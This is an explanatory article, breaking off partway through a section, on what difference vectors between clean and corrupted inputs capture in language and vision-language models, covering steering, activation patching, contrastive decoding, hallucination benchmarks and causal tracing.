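# What difference vectors from corrupted inputs capture

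## How is a difference vector made from a clean and a corrupted input?

To make a difference vector, researchers run a neural network on an intact input, called the clean input, and again on a damaged copy, called the corrupted input. They then subtract the network's internal numbers in the second run from those in the first. They often treat the result as the direction of an ability, such as recalling a fact or perceiving an image, and some add it back into a running model to strengthen that ability. The method comes from interpretability research, which studies how trained networks produce their outputs.

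The subtraction is simple, but its result is hard to interpret because corrupting an input can change several things at once. Suppose a model receives a sharp photograph of a dog and then a noisy copy. The dog's outline is clear in the first and faint in the second, so the model's perception of the dog changes. But the model is also likely to be more confident in its answer when the photograph is sharp, and noisy photographs are rare in training data. The difference vector combines the effects of all these differences in one list of numbers, with nothing to mark which part comes from which. The central question about difference vectors is whether they isolate perception or something that changes along with it, such as confidence, reliance on expectation, a bias towards certain answers, or a sign that the input is out-of-distribution (unlike the data, or the activations, that the model encounters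 in training and ordinary use).

### Activations, logits and images

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token from the ones so far. Each token has a position in the sequence. At every position the model holds a list of numbers, the activation, and a stack of layers revises it step by step. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, set out the rule for one layer, which in words is:

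new activation = old activation + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part has several attention heads that work in parallel, each bringing in information from earlier positions. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. A difference vector always belongs to a particular site, which is defined by a layer, a position, and either the residual stream or the output of one component, such as a single head.

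A vision-language model is a language model that also receives images. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides it into a visual encoder, a language model, and a link that passes the encoder's output to the language model in a usable form. In LLaVA, an open model that appears in much of this research, the software crops the image to a square and cuts it into 576 patches. The CLIP encoder turns each patch into a vector, and a small adapter network converts these vectors into 576 "visual tokens" of the same size as the language model's word vectors. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA, used a single trainable matrix as the adapter. The visual tokens go before the text in the sequence, and the same layers then process both.

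Visual tokens correspond roughly to regions of the picture, not to words. When Neo and colleagues replaced LLaVA 1.5's tokens for an object and its immediate surroundings (about 33 of 576) with an average token, the object disappeared from 72% of the descriptions that had previously included it.

Other models take in images differently. Among the eleven models compared in *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026), Fuyu has no separate image encoder, Emu3 turns the image into discrete tokens from its text vocabulary, and Llama 3.2 Vision accesses the image through extra attention layers without placing it in the sequence. Because Llama 3.2 Vision's language model has no image positions, a difference vector has to come from the text positions.

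### One pair and many pairs

Fix a site, and write h(x) for the activation there when the input is x. For a clean input x and its corrupted copy x′, the difference vector of the pair is

d = h(x) − h(x′)

and the average over N pairs is

v = (1/N) × [d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N].

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) made each vector from a single pair of prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise in the vector. Neither method requires a corrupted input, but the same procedure applies when the second member of each pair is a corrupted copy of the first.

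The average has a mathematical justification. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that if one wants a single vector to carry the activations of the second group onto their partners in the first, the mean of the differences gives the smallest expected squared error. The reason fits in a line. For any candidate vector u,

E‖d − u‖² = E‖d − E[d]‖² + ‖E[d] − u‖²,

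where E denotes the average over pairs. The first term on the right does not depend on u, and the second vanishes when u equals the mean.

The theorem concerns only the size of the error, not what the vector means. Averaging removes what varies from pair to pair and keeps what the pairs share. If one photograph shows a dog and the next shows a bus, averaging removes much of what is particular to dogs and buses. It keeps the loss of visual detail, which a researcher looking for "perception" wants, but it also keeps the speckle, because every corrupted copy has it. A larger sample makes the estimate of this mixture more precise but doesn't separate its parts.

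Some researchers use the first principal component of the differences (the line along which they vary most) instead of the mean. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this to compute what it calls a visual perception steering vector from the outputs of attention heads on original and noised images. The two runs also differ in text, because the original image is paired with a sentence listing objects that are present and the noised copy with a sentence listing absent objects. *Revis* (2026) gives a more direct reason for caution, because in deep layers its raw visual vector pointed in much the same direction as a vector for the language prior (what the model would answer from its expectations alone, without the image).

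### Common corruptions

Gaussian noise is the most common way to corrupt images. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds it in many small steps, each of which fades the picture slightly and adds fresh random values. After enough steps, only noise remains. In one example, a photograph of a black banana, the model's probability for "black" falls as the noise grows, and it comes to favour "yellow" and "green". The noise removes visual information and the model relies more on its language prior, so the difference vector captures both the lost information and the shift toward the prior.

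Blur removes fine detail, and graying removes colour but keeps shapes. Researchers can apply either to the whole picture or to one object. The corruption must still be present after the model prepares the image. Three of the models that Vankadaru and DuTell tested shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels a side, which removed most of the blur and noise added to the full-size originals. A difference vector made this way would have come from two nearly identical inputs. In a statistical fit, the weights for image clarity's effect on these models' answers were 0.06, 0.07 and −0.01 when the researchers corrupted the pictures before resizing, and 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33 when they did so afterward.

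An image can be corrupted by masking parts of it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (2024) repeatedly masks random parts of an image and averages the resulting features, on the grounds that the average is more stable than the features of any one image. Its vector runs from the original features to this average, so it steers the model towards the masked copies, whereas difference vectors usually steer away from the corrupted input. The image can also be removed entirely, and *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) describes the contrast between runs with and without it as a common way to obtain a "more-visual" direction.

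For text, the main alternative to noise is token replacement, which swaps key words for comparable ones so that the corrupted prompt is still an ordinary prompt. In arithmetic problems, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) replaced the numbers with random integers from the same set. Replacement also keeps the number of tokens the same, whereas dropping or inserting words changes it, so that position 7 in one run no longer matches position 7 in the other. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) therefore limits its patching to replaced and misspelled words, which keep the sequence length. For images, the equivalent is a counterfactual image, which is undamaged but differs in the relevant content. For example, *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) pairs an image of a puppy with one of a goat.

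### Steering and patching

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector v to its activations h while it runs, giving h + λv, where λ sets the strength. Adding the average difference vector from sharp and noisy images is meant to make the model attend more to the picture and invent less. *Steer Where It Matters* objects that the image may matter for only a few words of an answer, so adding the same vector at every word disturbs many that didn't need correcting.

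Activation patching serves diagnosis. The researcher copies an activation from one run into another and measures how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying one component's activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that component has something to do with the landmark. A standard measure is the logit difference LD, the logit of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer, from which *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) computes

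recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

If LD is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, the patch has recovered 3 of the 5 points lost, or 60%. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones they replace are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can give different answers. For example, if a component activates only when two earlier ones both work, repairing one of them restores nothing, but breaking either one damages the behaviour. Causal tracing is the form of patching that creates the corrupted run by adding random noise to the representation of key words, and its results depend on the amount of noise.

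Patching and difference vectors are closer than the separate names suggest. To patch a clean activation into the corrupted run is to replace h(x′) with h(x), and

h(x) = h(x′) + [h(x) − h(x′)] = h(x′) + d.

The patch adds that pair's whole difference vector at that site. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the same identity with the sign reversed because they patch the contrasting activation into the clean run. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) also writes the new activation as the old one plus a shift. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a formula for patching along one chosen direction, which adds only the component of d in that direction.

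If it is unclear what the vector captures, it is therefore also unclear what the patch transfers. If d for the dog photograph mixes the dog with the model's confidence, a full patch transfers both, and a high recovery score doesn't show which one mattered. Subtraction removes whatever the two inputs share and keeps everything else. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which finds the components that deal with who the leader is but misses those that register only that the answer is a country.

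Patching and steering still differ, despite the identity. A patch adds one pair's own d at full strength, so the site ends up with the activation the model produced on the clean input. Steering adds the average v at a strength the researcher picks, often on clean images and at many positions, and can create activations that no input would produce. The choice of site matters for both. Vankadaru and DuTell patched activations from edited copies of images and found that evidence about an object moves from the image positions to the answer position between 53% and 74% of the way through the layers. A vector taken from the answer position in an early layer can therefore hold little information about the dog.

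### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding makes the subtraction at the output. Leng and colleagues choose each word from the scores

(1 + α) × logits(clean) − α × logits(corrupted),

which equal the clean logits plus α times the difference between the two runs. Suppose that for the banana the clean image gives "yellow" a logit of 3 and "black" a logit of 2, and the noisy image gives 3 and 0. With α = 1, "yellow" stays at 3 while "black" rises to 4 and wins. Since a noisy image still supports good grammar and common sense, subtracting its scores can also promote nonsense. The method guards against this by discarding any word whose probability on the clean image is below a set fraction, normally a tenth, of the top word's.

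Contrastive decoding is also related to steering. Logits are the last activation multiplied by the unembedding matrix, so if we ignore the normalisation step that many models insert, contrastive decoding amounts to adding α × d at the final layer, with a new d for each word.

### Measuring the effect

Most work on images judges these methods by object hallucination, which is when a model reports objects that are not in the image. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced POPE, a test with questions like "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about objects in the image. The other half are about absent objects, chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image.

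The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects for which the model answers "yes"). A model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of about 67%. In the random setting, the early model mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" 96% of the time and had an F1 of 68% and an accuracy of 53%. Changing how readily a model answers "yes" can therefore change its POPE scores without changing how well it recognizes objects.

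The answer key is also flawed. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked the 500 images of the most common version by hand and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. After they corrected the labels and dropped the ambiguous questions, the model with the best average F1 fell to tenth of seventeen. Many models already answered over 90% of both kinds of question correctly, which leaves little room to measure an improvement.

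CHAIR, from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), measures hallucination in free-form descriptions. One version divides the number of hallucinated objects by the number of objects mentioned, and the other gives the share of sentences or captions with at least one hallucinated object. The wording of the request affects both. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a short caption", 32.7% of its captions contained a hallucinated object. When they asked for "a brief description", the texts were longer and 62.7% contained one. An intervention that only shortens a model's answers could therefore appear to reduce hallucination.

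The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation, as if the model had to answer at that layer. Neo and colleagues used it on LLaVA's visual tokens and found that, in later layers, the tokens increasingly decode to words for what the image contains. The reading is only approximate, because a middle layer need not store information in the format that the output step expects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that the method is also correlational and does not test how the decoded words affect the computation. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that a word ranked first at layer 10 may no longer rank highly at the final layer.

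A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. It learns a weight for each number in the activation and predicts a label, such as "dog present", from the weighted sum. According to course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, a probe needs its labels in advance and may not reflect what the model does in its original task. Probes are also closely related to difference vectors. Im and Li show that when a probe's weights start near zero, the first training step moves them roughly along the mean difference between the two groups. A probe that separates sharp photographs from noisy ones almost perfectly may be detecting only the noise.

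## What can the difference contain besides the ability under study?

A difference vector can contain any property that the corruption changes consistently. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, give this idea a precise form. They assume that a model stores concepts linearly: each concept has its own direction, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. If c lists the strengths for the clean input, c′ lists them for the corrupted input, and the columns of the matrix A are the directions, then

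h(x) − h(x′) = A(c − c′).

One example is the difference between the activations for "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". It mixes attractiveness, colour and texture, while the round shape and the frame, which both phrases share, cancel out.

### The components

Corrupting an image can change at least six properties at once:

- the content perceived, such as the presence of a dog
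- confidence in the answer
- reliance on the language prior
- answer bias, a tendency towards one reply, such as "yes", whatever the picture shows
- low-level image statistics, such as grain, contrast and sharpness
- a sign of unfamiliar input

Under the linear assumption, the average difference vector is

v = m₁a₁ + m₂a₂ + … + m₆a₆,

where each a is the direction of one property and each m is that property's average change from the corrupted input to the clean one. Some of the m's are negative. A noisy copy has more grain than the original, for example, so v points away from grain.

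In any one pair, a property changes by the average amount m plus a deviation specific to that pair. If the deviations are independent, averaging over N pairs shrinks them by a factor of √N and leaves m unchanged. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, saw this convergence in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They compared vectors by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Vectors from 5 to 30 samples varied widely, but those from 200 to 500 samples had cosines above 0.99 with one another. When the researchers kept the samples and changed the prompt format, the vectors had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.86 with one another. Sampling error can't explain differences that large, so they must come from the other things that each format changed.

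*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* makes the opposite claim about its own vectors, that varying only the answer option isolates the behaviour and cancels confounding variables. This is more plausible for its paired prompts, which differ by one letter, than for a photograph with noise on every pixel. But in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), the strength of steering on some datasets still depended on whether "A" or "B" stood for the desired answer, even though each letter did so equally often in the training pairs.

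In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a topic confound using ten concepts from a steering benchmark. They built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single cluster of topics. With the skewed set, the mean shift towards a concept had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, so the topic had caused the drop. With corrupted inputs, the imbalance is complete because only one group contains the corruption.

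Their own remedy, which needs no topic labels, suppresses directions along which other concepts in the dataset also vary. It scored 0.543 on the skewed set. A dataset of only clean and noisy images has no other concepts to compare with. Joshi and colleagues' proof that a method can recover individual concepts similarly requires that, for any two concepts, the data include pairs in which one changes while the other stays fixed. The pairs used to compute the "visual perception" vector in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* don't meet this requirement, because the list of objects in the text changes every time the image does.

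The sum also assumes that the components don't interact. Brain imaging researchers have long argued over the same assumption, because they also subtract activity in one condition from activity in another. *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) calls it "pure insertion", the idea that a task can gain a mental process without altering the others. In the paper's experiment, retrieving an object's name did not by itself activate a region involved in object recognition, but it strongly changed that region's response to objects. Subtraction gives only one number for such a region, which can't separate the interaction from other effects, so the paper recommends factorial designs, which vary two factors separately, to reveal it.

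*How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on a brain imaging technique, says that subtraction works when the two conditions have similar inputs and outputs and differ in the processing between them. Corrupted images break this rule because the inputs differ by design. *An information theory account of cognitive control* raises a concern close to the confidence reading. Researchers rarely measure how much information each condition carries, so a difference in brain activity may reflect uncertainty or workload instead of the process they are studying.

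### A worked example

Suppose that an activation has three perpendicular axes: perception, confidence and familiarity (which is lower for unfamiliar input). A researcher makes one average difference vector by adding noise to whole pictures and another by covering the main object with a plausible background.

| Corruption | Perception | Confidence | Familiarity | Length of vector | Cosine with perception axis |
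|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Masking | 6 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 6/7 = 0.86 |

Noise makes the picture look strange but hides only some of the object, so the noise vector contains more familiarity than perception. Steering with it adds 6 units of familiarity for every 3 units of perception, at any steering strength. Masking hides the object but leaves a fairly ordinary picture.

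The two vectors also agree fairly closely, with a cosine of (3×6 + 2×2 + 6×3)/(7×7) = 40/49, or 0.82. Much of this agreement comes from the confidence and familiarity they share, so the cosine alone does not show that both capture perception.

In a real model, nobody knows the perception axis in advance, and the axes may not be perpendicular. If the confidence axis had a cosine of 0.5 with the perception axis, a vector containing only confidence would still score 0.5 on perception, higher than the noise vector above. The visual and language-prior vectors in *Revis* overlapped in this way.

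### Cancellation

Subtraction can also remove what the researcher wants to capture. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model registers a dog with strength 10 in a sharp photograph and 9 in a slightly noisy one. Only 1 unit of "dog" remains in the difference, although both activations represent the dog strongly. The difference vector therefore contains less perception when the model perceives better despite the noise. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured such cancellation in contrastive decoding in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, where the degraded run still encoded whether the object was present.

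Heavier noise removes more of the dog, so less of it cancels in the subtraction. But it also takes the image further from the training data, which enlarges the part of the difference that comes from unfamiliar input, so no noise level avoids both problems.

Averaging also cancels the effects of perception when they point in opposite directions. Suppose the question is "Is there a dog in the image?" and half the pictures contain a dog. Visual evidence might push the activation 4 units towards "dog present" in the clean pictures with a dog and 4 units the other way in those without one, while noise brings both groups close to zero. The differences are then about +4 and −4, and they average to about zero. The average keeps only what the clean pictures have in common, such as the amount of visible detail. A fixed vector therefore can't supply information about whether a particular picture contains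 a dog. At best it could make later layers give more weight to evidence already in the activation.

In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) used a correction that depends on the image. They trained a probe to predict which of two objects, A or B, is closer to the camera from the difference between the objects' activations in the same picture. For each new picture, they shifted one object's activations along the probe's direction and the other's against it, using the probe's prediction for that picture to set the sign. On computer-generated scenes in which the farther object looked larger, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 50.2% to 90.8%. With a fixed sign, the same edit would have favoured object A in every picture, even when object B was closer.

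### Information encoded and information used

The word "perception" can mean either encoding information or using it. A model encodes information if someone can read it from the activations, for example with a linear probe, and uses it if the information affects the model's answer.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a tiny network that encodes a value it doesn't use. The network adds three numbers, i, j and k. One of its three hidden units holds i + j, another i + j + k, and the last k. The output copies the unit that holds the full sum and gives the others a weight of zero. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden units are 5, 9 and 4 and the output is 9. A probe can read 2 + 3 = 5 perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit would have no effect on the answer. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) states the general rule that a model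 can't use a property unless its activations encode it, but may encode a property without using it.

Vision-language models show the same gap on real tasks. Zou and Marttinen tested Qwen3-VL-8B on scenes in which the objects' vertical positions suggested the wrong answer about depth. A probe recovered the correct depth order from the model's activations in 99.0% of cases, but the model answered correctly in 42.8%. The probe relied on more than the typical positions of objects such as cups and sofas. On real photographs with the same kind of conflict, replacing the picture with a plain grey image lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.6% to 40.3%.

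*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on counterfactual images, such as a blue banana that a model may call yellow. Probes could recover the colour shown a tenth of the way through the layers, and they were almost equally confident whether the model went on to answer correctly or not. The distance between the activations for the blue banana and those for an ordinary yellow one hardly predicted success on individual pictures. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, was 0.528, where 0.5 is chance. Across seven of the models, the success rate instead followed the final gap between the logits for the visual answer and the expected one.

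Results on counting are similar. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) looked at cases in which two Qwen models gave the familiar number of parts instead of the number shown. A probe at some middle layer had given the correct count a probability above 0.5 in 49.8% of these cases for the smaller model and 62.5% for the larger. The familiar number dominated in later layers.

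A probe alone can't show whether a model uses a property, so researchers have to intervene on the activations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the activations and measures how the model's behaviour changes. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), it found that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with the property's importance to the task. Researchers can also test use by patching activations from one run into another. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied the activations for a yellow banana into the run on a blue one, at all positions of a chosen layer, 60% to 84% of the answers switched from the visible colour to the expected one, so the models were using what those activations encoded.

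A difference vector by itself is evidence only about what the model encodes, and only about the part that the corruption changed. Later layers may not use that part, just as the adding network does not use its first unit. Adding the vector to a running model and watching the answers can test whether the model uses what the vector contains, but it tests all of the contents together. Noise damages what the model encodes, so a vector from noisy images might restore lost detail. That would not help in the blue banana case, where the model has lost no detail. If the vector does help there, the more likely reason is that part of it makes the model rely more on the picture and less on the language prior.

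Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried to shift that balance with a vector from undamaged images. They subtracted the average activation for ordinary pictures from the average for counterfactual ones. In InternVL2, the vector corrected 16 of 293 answers and spoiled 6. It avoids noise but still has other components. Averaging over many colours removes most of what is specific to blue, but every counterfactual picture shows an object in an odd colour, so the remainder may partly signal that something looks unusual.

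### Predictions of each reading

The readings overlap, but each would leave a different pattern of results if its component were responsible for the vector's effect.

| Reading | Transfer to another corruption | Dependence on image content | Inputs that are already clean | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Good, if both corruptions hide the same content | Strong: the benefit disappears with a grey or mismatched picture | Little change for obvious objects, some gain for small or faint ones | Corrects wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers, and spoils few right ones |
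| Confidence | Good, for any corruption that makes the model unsure | Weak: certainty rises even with an uninformative picture | Higher probability for the answer the model already preferred | Makes right and wrong answers firmer, and changes few of them |
| Distribution shift | Poor if the vector holds the trace of one corruption, better if it holds a general sign of unfamiliar input | Depends on the picture's quality, not on what it shows | No gain, and possible harm at high strength | Helps on damaged inputs, with changes on clean ones unrelated to correctness |
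| Answer bias | Only to corruptions that tilt the answers the same way | None: the push is the same for every picture | The same tilt as on damaged inputs | Corrects one kind of error and adds the other |

A vector that weakens reliance on the language prior should help when the picture contradicts expectation, as with a black banana, and make little difference when the picture matches it. Comparing the two cases would reveal this effect, but the table leaves that comparison out.

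Transfer between corruptions is the weakest test of perception, since a vector that captured only confidence would also transfer. In the worked example, shared unwanted components also produced a high cosine. The effect on answers is more informative, because a method that only makes the model more likely to answer "yes" will miss fewer objects that are present but report more that are absent.

*BTS* (2026) found such a tilt in contrastive decoding with LLaVA 1.5. When the corrupted input was a noisy image, answers changed from "no" to "yes" three times as often as the reverse on POPE questions about objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. False reports of objects rose from 141 to 220 in 2,400 questions. When the corrupted input had no image at all, the changes were balanced. Only 19 of the 54 answers that changed under image removal also changed under noise, so the two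 corruptions mostly affected different questions.

A difference vector can pick up a bias towards one answer from the choice of examples. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes how this happens in text tasks with two labels. If a model's failures fall mostly in one class, subtracting its failures from its successes also subtracts one label from the other, so the vector points towards a label. Using the first principal component instead of the mean did not help. Corrupted images create the same problem whenever the corruption shifts most answers towards one label.

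### Benchmark scores as evidence

If adding a "perception" vector raises the score on a hallucination test, this shows that the vector carries the ability to perceive only if nothing else in it could have raised the score. On POPE, a constant can also raise the score. Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrastive term with a single constant, the same for all 9,000 questions. The best constant brought LLaVA 1.5 to 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for ordinary decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tested. They found it by trying many values against the benchmark, which inflates the result. But a constant contains no information about any picture, so a gain of this size is not evidence of better perception.

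There is also a mathematical objection. Let J be the matrix that describes how the output logits respond to a small change in the activation. Adding v changes the logits by about Jv. If some direction u has no effect, so that Ju = 0, then

J(v + u) = Jv,

and v + u steers exactly as v does. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude from this that behaviour can't identify a unique vector. In one of their experiments, two vectors for sentiment had a cosine of −0.54, but the outputs they produced scored almost the same. That result is less striking than it looks, because two vectors that point in nearly opposite directions and give the same outputs may both be having little effect. The prompt formats that Braun and colleagues compared are better evidence. All seven produced vectors that moved the answers in the intended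 direction on average, and did so about equally well, despite cosines as low as 0.07. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, suspects that many behaviours don't correspond to a single straight direction at all, in which case several different vectors could each be a rough approximation.

To support the inference from score to ability, a researcher would need to show that vectors without the perceptual component don't produce the same gain. Testing a random vector of equal length rules out only the effect of disturbing the model. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) points out that a vector learned in the same way for a competing purpose controls for what the two learned vectors share, which a random vector does not. The gain should also depend on the picture, and the vector should reduce both kinds of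 error.

Even a vector that passed all these tests could consist mostly of something other than the ability. The noise vector in the worked example has a cosine of 0.43 with the perception direction, and its 3 units of perception might be enough to improve a model's answers. The vector would then contain some of the ability, but it would still be wrong to call it the direction of that ability or to use a new activation's component along it to measure how well the model sees.

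## How much do causal tracing results depend on the noise?

Causal tracing is the best-studied case of this problem in language models, because researchers have run the same tasks with noise and with token replacement and compared the results. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to find where a model recalls a fact.

### The original experiment

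Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts that it could complete correctly. A typical prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". Each prompt goes through three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". (An embedding is the vector that represents a token before the first layer.)
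3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but overwrite one activation, at one token and one layer, with its value from the clean run.

If P is the probability of the right answer, the two measures are

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted).

The noise lowered the average probability from 27.0% to 8.47%, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at the subject's last token, in layer 15, had an average indirect effect of 8.7 points, nearly half of the total. The importance of this site was a new discovery. Restoring late layers at the last token of the prompt also helped, as expected, because the model computes its answer there.

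Meng and colleagues restored the feed-forward outputs and the attention outputs separately to see which part of the layer mattered. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the feed-forward outputs had an effect of up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs 1.6 points. When they held the later feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject as the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

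Restoring an activation adds that prompt's whole difference vector d. This may supply more than the identity of the Space Needle, because the noise also lowers the model's confidence in its answer and gives it embeddings that don't match any word.

### The size of the noise

The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. If the components of an embedding vary independently around zero with standard deviation σ, adding noise of 3σ produces a vector roughly √(1 + 3²) = √10 ≈ 3.2 times as long as the original, with a cosine similarity to it of about 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. The corrupted embedding is therefore much longer than an ordinary word's embedding and points mostly in a random direction.

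Weaker noise would keep the embedding closer to a real one. At a standard deviation of σ, its cosine with the original embedding would be about 0.71. But when Meng and colleagues tried noise that weak, the model's answers changed too little to measure what any one activation contributed. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that even with noise slightly below the original level, the model can still produce the right answer. Causal tracing needs noise strong enough to prevent that, but such noise moves the embeddings far from any in training.

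Meng and colleagues tested whether the form of the noise mattered by trying uniform noise, noise with the mean and covariance of real embeddings, and noise that also covered the token after the subject. The effects became smaller, but the site at the subject's last token remained. They also found similar patterns in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) after adjusting the noise to the size of each model's embeddings. All of these checks used random noise rather than replacing the Space Needle with another landmark, so they could not reveal an effect that all kinds of noise share.

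The averages also hide considerable variation between prompts. In the original paper, the decisive token for "Windows Media Player" was "Windows", not the last word. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the tracing with the same settings and found that the pattern was less stable than first reported and that many individual facts lacked two distinct sites.

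### Noise and replacement in factual recall

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared corrupting a prompt with noise to replacing it with another prompt. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts with the same number of tokens and different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". GPT-2 XL gave the right answers an average probability of 49.0%. For replacement, each prompt in a pair served as the corrupted version of the other. For noise, they followed the 2022 causal tracing method.

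They then restored the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token, five layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise but hardly peaked with replacement. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement, whether they measured probability or logit difference. GPT-2 Large, a smaller model, showed the same contrast.

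The number of layers restored together also affects the peak. With noise and the probability measure, restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers individually. The peak was weak when layers were restored one at a time. Part of the pattern reported in 2022 therefore came from restoring ten layers at once.

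The claim about the subject's last token is a separate matter. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at that token by the total effect at the middle tokens of the subject:

| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |

Replacement gave the last token a larger share than noise did on both measures, which strengthened the evidence that the last token is special. It also weakened the evidence that middle layers are special.

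The linear picture of activations suggests one reason for the higher peak under noise. The difference d between a clean prompt and its noised copy contains the Eiffel Tower's identity along with changes in confidence and familiarity. If the second prompt instead names Kinkakuji, d contains one landmark minus the other, and confidence and familiarity largely cancel because both prompts are ordinary and the model answers both correctly. Restoring an activation after noise can therefore help both by supplying the landmark and by giving later layers an ordinary input again.

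But competition between answers could also explain the gap. After replacement, the rest of the network still pushes the output towards "Kyoto", and the restored activation has to outweigh that push, which it doesn't have to do after noise. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and Zhang and Nanda explicitly do not claim that the noise results are illusory or inflated.

Symmetric replacement also can't produce a general "fact recall" vector. When each prompt in a pair serves as both clean and corrupted, the pair contributes the difference vectors d and −d, so the average over all pairs is exactly zero. This doesn't affect patching, where each prompt receives its own d and the researcher averages the effects.

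### Different heads on the name task

Zhang and Nanda also studied how a smaller model, GPT-2 Small, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Earlier work had identified the attention heads that do this task. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

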